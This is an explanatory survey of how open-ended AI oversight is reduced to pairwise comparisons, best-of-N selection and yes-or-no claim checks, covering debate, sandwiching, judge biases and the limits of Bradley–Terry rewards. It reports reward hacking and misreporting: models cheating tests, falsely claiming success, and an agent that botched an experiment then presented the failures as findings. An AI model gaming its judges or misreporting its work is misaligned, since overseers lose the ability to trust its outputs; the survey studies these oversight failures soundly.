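# Turning open-ended oversight into choices among candidates and yes-or-no claims

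## What does it mean to turn an open-ended judgment into a choice or a yes-or-no question?

A program can evaluate some AI outputs by checking whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. But an essay, a research report or a page of medical advice has no answer key and no fixed set of options, so a person or another model, called the *judge*, has to decide how good it is. That decision is an *open-ended judgment*. Open-ended judgments are slow and often wrong, so developers tend to replace them with smaller ones. They ask the judge which of two outputs is better, which of many to keep, or whether each statement in an output is true, and then combine the answers into a result. This replacement is called a *reduction*.

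Current training often replaces open-ended judgments with choices or yes-or-no questions. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers systems that write a checklist for each instruction and have an AI judge or a small program mark every item, and others that run repeated comparisons when scoring outputs separately doesn't distinguish them. *EvoRS* (2026) lists pairwise comparators and claim-by-claim factuality scorers among the usual training signals for open-ended text. It is much less clear how much of the original judgment these replacements preserve.

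### Why free-form output is hard to judge

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a certain drug lowers the risk of stroke, and the model returns a 900-word memo. The memo describes a study in which patients on the drug had a third fewer strokes than patients off it, and it correctly reports the dose, the number of patients and the length of follow-up. But it doesn't mention that doctors in the study had prescribed the drug mostly to patients whose blood pressure was already under control, which lowers the risk of stroke by itself. This is a confound, a difference between the groups that could produce the result even if the drug did nothing, so the study can't establish that the drug lowers the risk.

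Someone who checks the memo line by line finds nothing wrong before the last line. To reject it, they have to think of something the memo leaves out. Omissions seem unusually hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it, and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 of the errors and made 512 comments in total, but Litvak did not assess whether the comments were correct. Together, the reviewers caught 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions.

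Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though many are still easy to judge. For example, everybody can recognize a picture of a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes it one. The problematic tasks are the fuzzy ones on which people make systematic errors, and for most readers the stroke memo is one of these. Crisp tasks can also be hard to check, since some answers are either right or wrong but can't be graded by a simple rule. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) calls such cases "hard-to-verify".

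These problems get worse when the model knows more than its judge. Research on that situation is called *scalable oversight*, though the term's meaning has changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases where a true evaluation takes too many resources to run every time, so a designer combines a few true evaluations with many calls to an imperfect proxy that is easier to run. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs.

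Scalable oversight can't be limited to tasks with answer keys, because many questions that matter for safety don't have them. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely deploy a possibly dangerous model just to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers run substitute experiments instead, and then someone has to make a high-stakes, open-ended judgment about how much they can infer from the results about the real case.

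### The reductions in notation

Write *x* for the task and *y* for an output. An open-ended judgment takes (*x*, *y*) and returns an opinion about quality. *Pointwise scoring* makes that opinion a number, given to one output seen alone. The reductions have these shapes:

- Comparison: (x, y₁, y₂) → winner
- Selection: (x, y₁, …, y_N) → one of the y's
- Decomposition: (x, y) → claims c₁, …, c_k → verdicts v₁, …, v_k, each 0 or 1 → score s

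In a *pairwise comparison*, the model writes a second memo on the same question, and a judge picks the better one. Outputs sampled for the same task are called *candidates*. Suppose the second memo is clumsier but mentions the blood-pressure problem and concludes that the study can't settle the matter. A judge who sees why that problem matters will pick the second memo, but one who doesn't may well prefer the first, since it at least answers the question. If both memos miss the confound, the judge still picks one of them.

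*Best-of-N selection* does this with many candidates. For example, the model writes sixteen memos and the judge keeps one. If three of them deal with the confound, the judge has to find one of those three, but if none does, no judge can pick a good memo.

In *decompose-and-verify*, someone splits the memo into short claims and checks each one. A formula called an *aggregation rule* then turns the verdicts into a score. Suppose there are 45 claims, and all are supported except the conclusion. The average is 44/45, or about 0.98, and the minimum is 0, so the choice of rule determines whether the memo is rated nearly perfect or worthless. A less careful checker might mark the conclusion as supported because the study's own abstract states it, in which case both rules give 1.

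A *rubric* is a variant of decomposition that takes its yes-or-no criteria from the task instead of the output, so it can include "says whether the two groups differed in blood pressure" even when the memo doesn't cover that. A judge can also give one right-or-wrong verdict on the whole answer, as in the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). This is decomposition with a single claim, in which the judge answers the original question but can reply only "right" or "wrong".

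### Where the reductions came from

Comparison is the oldest, and it came from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. An observer compares two specimens many times and answers only "better" or "worse". The same observer answers differently on different occasions, and Thurstone used the proportion of "better" answers to estimate how far apart the specimens are. In the simplest version, S₁ − S₂ = √2 · z, where S₁ and S₂ are positions on a scale with an arbitrary zero, z is the point on the normal curve that matches the proportion, and the unit is the spread of an observer's impressions of one specimen. A specimen judged better half the time has the same position as the other, and one judged better 84% of the time is about 1.4 units higher.

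In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train agents. People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. They then fitted a *reward model*, a function that predicts these choices through the Bradley–Terry model (a relative of Thurstone's). They trained the agent to score well on this reward model. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behavior for which no reward function was available.

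In *reinforcement learning*, the training method used here, each output a model produces receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The model can therefore learn to exploit any gap between the measured reward and what the designers wanted. *Reward hacking* is a rise in measured reward without the improvement the reward was meant to track. Christiano and colleagues encountered it when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. On the game Pong, the reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless volleys. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. Reward hacking also occurs in newer models. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from spring 2026 showing that, on coding tasks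 with no possible solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

A human choice between clips works only if the human can see which clip is better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for tasks where an answer has a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. Two AI agents each state an answer and then argue in short turns, and a person picks the winner. Each agent gains by exposing flaws in the other's answer. If an answer is too long to read (their example is a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing), the agents show the judge only the small parts in dispute. A judge of the stroke memo might read a few lines about blood pressure and skip most of the 900 words. Later experiments on debate have given mixed results. *Calibrating Conservatism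 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two other proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, as breaking a hard evaluation into simpler subproblems that people can supervise and then recombine.

To test whether any of this works, researchers need cases where someone knows the truth. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed what became known as *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and experts come in only at the end to grade the result. Cotra's main example was free-form health advice.

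The first sandwiching experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, used four-option multiple-choice questions. Some were exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. People chatting with an unreliable assistant got 75% of the exam questions right, against 57% on their own and 66% for the best version of the model alone. On the stories, the figures were 77%, 49% and 67%. Participants themselves thought of asking the assistant about each option as a separate true-or-false question. The researchers acknowledged that unambiguous multiple-choice questions are a "relatively unrealistic" setting. Their choice of format has shaped a lot of later work.

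### Where the difficulty can come back

Every reduction has three stages: someone produces the options or claims, someone judges them, and something combines the verdicts. The difficulty of the original judgment can return at any stage.

Experimenters often produce the options in advance, which makes this step easy to overlook. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made two-option questions from multiple-choice datasets by keeping the correct answer and drawing one wrong answer at random. This guarantees the judge that exactly one option is right, a guarantee that no overseer of free-form output has. Debaters who write their own answers, as Irving and colleagues intended, may both be wrong. In a later talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described debate over two-choice questions and expected that open-ended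 questions would probably need extra mechanisms, with more leeway for models to choose which version of a claim to defend.

A badly chosen option can also make the verdict uninformative. *QUEST* (2026) trained agents to write research reports and compared each report with one from a stronger model. The judge answered "lose" almost every time, so the reward became useless.

A list of yes-or-no claims taken from the stroke memo cannot contain the sentence the memo lacks. A rubric can include a question about blood pressure, but only if its author has already thought of the confound, which was the hard part.

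A yes-or-no claim can be as hard to judge as the open-ended question it replaces. One of the memo's 45 claims, "The drug lowers the risk of stroke", is also the doctor's question. Bowkis and colleagues object that most existing oversight protocols assume one person can judge each subquestion clearly and correctly, even though experts will still disagree on some of them. They argue that splitting a question still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole. How often that holds for safety research is an open question. Criteria that look easy to judge can also fail to distinguish better candidates from worse ones. Before trying comparisons, the *QUEST* developers had a judge mark each rubric criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, and about half the scores were close to the maximum.

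Recombining verdicts can give a wrong answer even if every verdict is right, as it did when averaging gave the memo 0.98. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about errors that occur together. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If the 10% comes entirely from one assumption that all ten papers share, the probability is 10%. Reading any one of the papers more carefully won't reveal whether the chances are independent or come from a shared assumption.

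### Three tests for a reduction

Reducing an open-ended judgment to a choice or a yes-or-no question raises three questions. Does success on the reduced task imply success on the original? Are the errors the same on both tasks? Do the answers to those two questions still hold once a model trains on the verdicts?

Testing for success on the original open-ended question requires a separate measure of that success. In sandwiching, experts provide it. Bowman and colleagues used the datasets' answers instead, which made the experiment feasible but meant that it measured only how well people picked the right option. It didn't test whether the same people could have assessed a free-form memo. One participant remarked that the more open to interpretation a question was, the more the assistant seemed to make things up.

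Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors match. A tired reader of stroke memos makes scattered mistakes, while a claim checker who never looks beyond the text accepts every memo whose only flaw is an omission. The two could be equally accurate on a given set of memos, yet one could be far more dangerous than the other. The direction of error also matters, at least for training. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

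Most experiments test judges on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs. Kenton and colleagues say their debate results give no direct evidence about debate as a training method. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, so a judge's accuracy on memos written before training may not predict its accuracy on memos written after it. A model rewarded for the average of its claim verdicts could double the length of the stroke memo by adding 45 true sentences, which would raise the score from 0.978 to 0.989 without adding support for the conclusion.

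## Is it easier to compare two outputs than to judge one?

People usually find it easier to compare two items than to score one. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave a variety of judgment tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs. The workers' answers were less noisy and typically faster when they chose which of two items had more of some quality than when they gave a number. But each comparison carried less information, because "the second is better" leaves out how much better. So comparison gives more accurate estimates only if its noise is low enough to make up for the lost information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives conditions for when this happens, which depend on how noisy the two kinds of answer are but not on the number of items.

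The evidence is more mixed for AI judges. Comparing outputs helped them a lot in some experiments but made them easier to mislead in others.

### What a comparison makes easier

A judge who scores memos from 1 to 10 has to decide what a 7 means and then keep to that standard. Comparing two memos doesn't require such a standard, which helps because standards drift. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that AI evaluators' scores shifted a lot with the language of a text, but how often the better answer in a pair scored at least as high as the worse one stayed about the same across languages. A shift like this cancels out when both candidates are in the same language.

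Scores also tend to bunch at the top. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), models chose among several of their own solutions to programming and mathematics problems. On one problem, the model gave 12 of its 16 solutions the maximum score and picked one that passed the example tests but was too slow for large inputs. When it was given the solutions in pairs, it picked a faster one that was correct. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B ended up with a correct solution 73.3% of the time by comparing solutions and 66.1% by scoring them one at a time. Comparing also did better when both methods used 64 model calls per problem: a smaller model averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks by comparing and 33% by scoring. In these experiments, comparing meant scoring two solutions side by side from 1 to 10, so the results show the benefit of seeing two candidates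 together but don't show whether dropping numerical scores would help.

A second candidate can also draw attention to an error. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) describes a competition problem about arranging the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle, where rotations count as different arrangements. One solution gave 8 arrangements and another gave 56. Their reasoning was nearly the same, but the first fixed the 7 in one place and did not multiply by its seven possible positions. Of five AI judges that saw both solutions, four picked the right one and the fifth had no preference. Similarly, a reader of the first stroke memo might think of blood pressure only after seeing a second memo that mentions it.

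*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested comparing and scoring on 500 pairs of programs, using an automatic test to establish which ones worked. Comparing was 86% accurate and scoring was 59% accurate, mainly because the judge accepted many broken programs when scoring, though it recognized most working ones. In a larger experiment from the same paper, comparing required far fewer judgments but wasn't more accurate. On 64 hard problems with 20 candidates each, the judge picked a working program 23% of the time using 40 comparisons per problem, and 26% of the time using 280 separate scores.

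### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a judge that seems accurate overall can choose well among answers to the same prompt. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt from similar models. Each answer had a reference score that stood in for its true quality. GPT-5 was the judge and scored every answer from 0 to 100.

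GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, which many developers would consider acceptable, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, so a judge can get a fairly high overall correlation just by distinguishing between those prompts. But this doesn't help it choose among four answers to one prompt. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's.

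Landesberg measured the quality of the choices by *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best candidate − random pick)

Each term is an average quality. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74. A judge who always finds the best answer has a recovery of 100%, and one who scores all four the same and picks at random has 0%. A judge who picks the second-best answer does worse than random, because 0.70 is below the average. On the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores gave a recovery of 21.0%.

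Ties were a large part of the problem. Although GPT-5 could use any number from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 66.5% of the time. Landesberg then asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, with "tie" as an option. Ties fell from 59.8% under scoring to 3.9% under comparison, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When GPT-5's scores had tied but the reference scores differed, comparison almost always produced a winner, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy was 66.3% when the two answers were close in quality and 94.1% when they were far apart.

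The 61.2% is too optimistic for ordinary use. Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 were controls that set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. Judges get nearly all of these right, and these pairs weigh heavily in the recovery figure because their answers differ so much in quality. When Landesberg added unhelpful answers to the main scoring experiment, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% with the same judge. The gap between 21.1% and 61.2% is more informative than either number because both methods were tested on the same pairs.

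It is less clear whether the gain carries over to choosing among four answers. In one analysis of 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons recovered 51.3%, against 20.7% for scoring, but almost none of those prompts had a comparison for every pair of candidates. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons for each prompt, scoring did better. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% by comparing and 26.2% by scoring on 100 prompts, and GPT-5 recovered 68.6% by comparing and 79.8% by scoring on 40 prompts. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% in the main experiment that neither figure is very reliable.

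A judge can also break ties without comparing outputs, by averaging its possible scores. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, and developers usually keep only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one memo a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. Both memos get an 8, but their averages, weighted by probability, are 8.4 and 7.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this method on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.0% with the most likely score, 88.0% with the average, and 89.7% when it was asked which answer was better, so averaging closed most of the gap. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with averaged scores (79.3%) than with the best version of the "which is better?"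 question (74.2%).

Landesberg tried a similar idea with less success. Averaging five separate scores for each answer reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. So some of comparison's advantage on those data may come from seeing both answers, not just from a finer scale.

### How comparison magnifies surface features

Seeing two outputs together draws attention to whatever differs between them, including things that shouldn't matter. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models on two sets of answer pairs. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers with human preferences, and LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. Comparing worked better on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time by comparing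 and 52.3% by scoring, though some of that gap probably comes from tied scores. But scoring worked better on the adversarial pairs, where GPT-3.5 got 52.4% right by scoring and 36.1% by comparing, which is worse than guessing. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o-mini (78.1% by scoring and 68.0% by comparing) and GPT-4o (87.8% and 85.9%).

Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong comparisons and found that 64 of them accurately described what was wrong with the worse answer, even though the judge had chosen it. The researchers then had the judge write an assessment of each answer separately before comparing them. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 68.0% to 78.1%. When it wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 68.7%, which suggests that the second answer had been distorting the judge's reading of the first. On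 ordinary pairs, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1% with separate assessments.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the effect of style alone. They wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. They took answers that followed every rule and made versions that were more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges were told to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. When four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters scored the two versions separately, they gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. When the same models compared the versions directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time.

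In a second experiment, the researchers recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its content, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases under comparison and 9% under scoring, and all three styles had about the same effect. A flip isn't necessarily an error, because the judge's original preference may have been wrong. A low flip rate could also mean that scores respond weakly to everything, including real improvements, but the formatting data are evidence against this. When answers that broke one or two of the rules also sounded assertive, comparison became much less accurate at rejecting them, while scoring stayed about as accurate.

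Forcing a judge to choose between two outputs can also create a difference where the judge sees hardly any. In a small study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models scored pairs of answers. One model's scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10, and the other's by 0.36. Both models still picked winners when comparing the answers, but on many questions the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

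Training a model on such verdicts rewards the style that wins. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench to sound more assertive. Those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores. The experiment didn't involve training a model.

Singh and colleagues trained one model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs, using automatic tests to decide which verdicts were right. On one programming benchmark it reached 53.9%, against 47.4% for a model trained to score programs one at a time. Training the judge on pairs of wrong programs would have let the model hack the reward by writing empty programs and correctly judging them wrong, so the researchers used only pairs with at least one correct program. Applying that rule to essays or research reports would require already knowing which ones are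 good.

### Comparing one aspect at a time

Guan and Du tried to keep the benefits of comparison while controlling what the judges compare. They sampled eight candidate solutions per problem and ran a knockout tournament. In each match, five AI judges compared two candidates. Each judge had different instructions, such as looking for mistakes or checking unusual cases. The candidate with more votes advanced.

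They compared this with two simpler methods. In one, the same five judges looked at each candidate alone and answered yes or no, and the candidate with the most approvals won. The other was a tournament in which the judge decided only which solution was better. It did this five times per match, so this tournament used as many judge calls as the tournament by aspect. The table gives the results for candidates from GPT-5.2, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

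| Task | Comparison by aspect | Yes-or-no approval by aspect | Generic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 82.67% | 78.00% | 69.33% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 39.78% | 36.56% | 31.18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.00% | 12.67% | 11.00% |
| Finding a legal chess move | 70.00% | 62.00% | 61.67% |
| Finding the best chess move (advantage in pawns) | 1.982 | 1.856 | 1.519 |

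Generic comparison came last on every task. With candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it again came last on four of the five tasks. On AIME it did only slightly better than taking GPT-5.2's most common answer, which gave 66.00%. A lack of compute doesn't explain these poor results, since a tournament processes each candidate several times and can use about four times as much input as the approvals. Compute does complicate the comparison between the first two columns, because the better method also used more of it.

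Guan and Du attribute the gain to the variety of the aspects, because five answers to the same generic question are likely to share errors. But some of the gain could come from telling the judge what to look for and how, which might help even in a single query. On the mathematics problems, two of the five judges assessed general correctness, one by summarizing the solution and the other by looking for mistakes, while the generic judge was asked only which solution was "better".

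The wording affects which candidate wins. When Guan and Du added a judge that preferred shorter solutions and gave it three votes, the winning AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter. Accuracy on the two mathematics competitions fell by at most three problems in any setting.

### Order effects and circular preferences

AI judges often favor a candidate because of its place in the prompt, which researchers call *position bias*. *BayesJudge* (2026) asked three models to compare summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second summary, by 273 cases to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to balanced, at 68 to 38.

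The size of the bias varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half when every pair appeared in both orders. Among 21 judges, the distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. A figure near zero doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, since a judge may favor the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Order also affects scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order of the items in a scoring rubric could change which candidate ranked first. This happened 21% to 38% of the time even for the judge with the lowest average bias.

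The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the candidates. Guan and Du kept a judge's preference only if it was the same both times, and otherwise picked a candidate at random. This doubles the number of judgments and removes the systematic advantage of a position, but it doesn't establish which candidate is better. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality, so many of the hardest choices may be decided at random. Swapping also doesn't correct for the influence of style. When Tripathi and colleagues combined the verdicts from both orders, a change in tone still flipped 35% of preferences.

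Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer memo A to memo B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences are *intransitive*, and no ranking can agree with all three. Scoring each memo separately avoids this problem, because numbers always have an order. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B gave intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples and Llama-3-70B in 7.6%. Guan and Du found them in about 2% to 11% of triples, depending on the judge and the aspect. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences generally became less consistent as the models it compared became more similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent throughout.

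When preferences are intransitive, the winner depends on which candidates are compared with each other. Developers often rank models by comparing each one with a single reference model, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) argues that the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of judge. In a knockout tournament, the result can depend on the draw. Guan and Du tried five random draws, and GPT-5.2's AIME result varied between 80.67% and 84.00%, a small range compared with the 13-point gap between comparison by aspect and generic comparison. They explain that most problems had several correct candidates, so an unlucky draw for one rarely eliminated them all.

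Zhou and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which always produces a ranking because it gives every candidate one number. But if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the model gives all three the same number, and readers can't tell from the ranking alone whether the judge found them equally good or made inconsistent choices.

### What happens when people compare

Psychologists have studied the same contrast under the names *joint evaluation*, in which people see the options together, and *separate evaluation*, in which each person sees only one. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered $24 on average for the first and $20 for the second. People who saw both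 offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second.

Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but a torn cover looks bad by itself. People who see the options together therefore give more weight to features that are hard to evaluate alone. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated a later set of Hsee's experiments and mostly found the same kind of reversal.

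In the dictionary case, comparison led people to give more weight to the feature that mattered for using the book, but it can also give weight to features that matter less. A reader who sees a second stroke memo may realize that the first should have discussed blood pressure, but may also start to find the first hesitant because the second sounds more confident. Hsee's account predicts that comparison will change the verdict in both cases, but doesn't guarantee that the new verdict will be better.

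People's direct choices and their scores may also diverge more when the question is subjective. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) compared people's direct choices with choices inferred from their scores. The statistical evidence for a difference was stronger on more subjective tasks, such as judging advertising taglines. This doesn't show which format was more accurate.

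### Why the experiments disagree

The best-supported explanation is that the difference between the two outputs varies from pair to pair. Jeong and colleagues used the same judges on ordinary and adversarial pairs, and the better method depended on the kind of pair. Comparison should help most when the main difference between two outputs is the one that matters. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) applies this idea to training judges, using pairs in which one response meets a criterion, the other doesn't, and everything else stays fixed. Tripathi and colleagues did the reverse in their formatting experiment, keeping quality fixed and changing the style. Most real pairs differ in both quality and style. Training a model against a judge may make its outputs more like those in the adversarial pairs, but none of these experiments measured that.

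The question put to the judge also matters. Guan and Du's results show that a generic comparison can do worse than approval by aspect, so experiments with one pair of prompts don't establish that comparison generally beats scoring.

Comparison's advantage also depends on how outputs are scored. Comparison easily outperforms a judge whose scores tie 60% of the time, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that finer scores would narrow the gap. It is uncertain whether they would do so on Landesberg's pairs, where the five-score average helped only a little.

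Stronger judges may handle comparison better, but the evidence conflicts. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, the harm from comparing adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 points for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better by comparing, while smaller models often did better by scoring. But Tripathi and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama changed its preference more often than the 3-billion-parameter one (37.8% against 32.8%). Their judges and GPT-4o all date from 2024, so it's hard to know how easily a confident tone would mislead a current model.

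How well comparison works may also depend on the subject. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly compared and rewrote answers to 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy rose in mathematics, physics and biology, but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences. They suggest that repeated selection amplifies noise where the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the humanities and social sciences group had only eight questions, and the rewriting, rather than the comparisons, could have caused some of the decline.

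## Does knowing which output is better tell us whether it is good enough?

A doctor can know for certain which of two stroke memos is better and still not know whether to rely on it. Comparisons rank the outputs for a task but don't show which ones are acceptable. This follows from the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to turn comparisons into rewards.

### What the Bradley–Terry model leaves open

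The model gives each output a number, r(x, y), for its quality as a response to task x. The chance that a judge prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The *logistic function* σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

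Now add some amount c(x) to the quality of every output for the task. It cancels:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Every predicted comparison stays the same, so no number of comparisons on that task can reveal c(x). Statisticians say that the constant is *unidentified*. Suppose that a quality of 0 is just good enough for a doctor to use. The three cases below then differ in the way that matters most to the doctor:

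| | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Acceptable memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | All three |
| Case 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Only A |
| Case 3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | None |

In all three cases, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. A judge therefore can't learn which case is real from any number of comparisons between the memos.

Because c(x) can differ between tasks, rewards from different tasks aren't comparable either. A reward model might give 7 to a memo about strokes and 2 to one about tax law, but comparisons within each task provide no evidence that the first memo is better. Judges could put all the tasks on one scale by comparing outputs across tasks ("which memo answers its own question better?"), but that scale would still have an arbitrary zero, as Thurstone's did in 1927.

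### Two ways of grading professional work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) grades models by comparing their work with that of professionals. It contains 1,320 tasks collected from people in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and each comes with a deliverable, such as a report or a slide deck, that a professional produced. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled deliverables from models and professionals, spending an average of more than an hour on each comparison.

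The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. The experts who judged the comparisons agreed with each other only 71% of the time. They may have recognized some of the models, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The research group Epoch AI grades models against a fixed standard, the one it sets for its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard on any task, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

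An October round of the same project shows that a model can get much of a task right and still fail. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that each model got 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading lists. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Epoch would have rejected or revised every deliverable if a person had submitted it.

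One of their examples is a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report on that experiment could be worthless even if it met most of the items on a grading list.

### Why a model can win often and never pass

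The simplest reason is that the reference may not be good enough. If the professional's memo and the model's memo both leave out the confound but the model's is better written, the model wins and the doctor still can't use the result. A usable memo can also lose to an excellent one. So a win rate can be higher or lower than the share of acceptable outputs.

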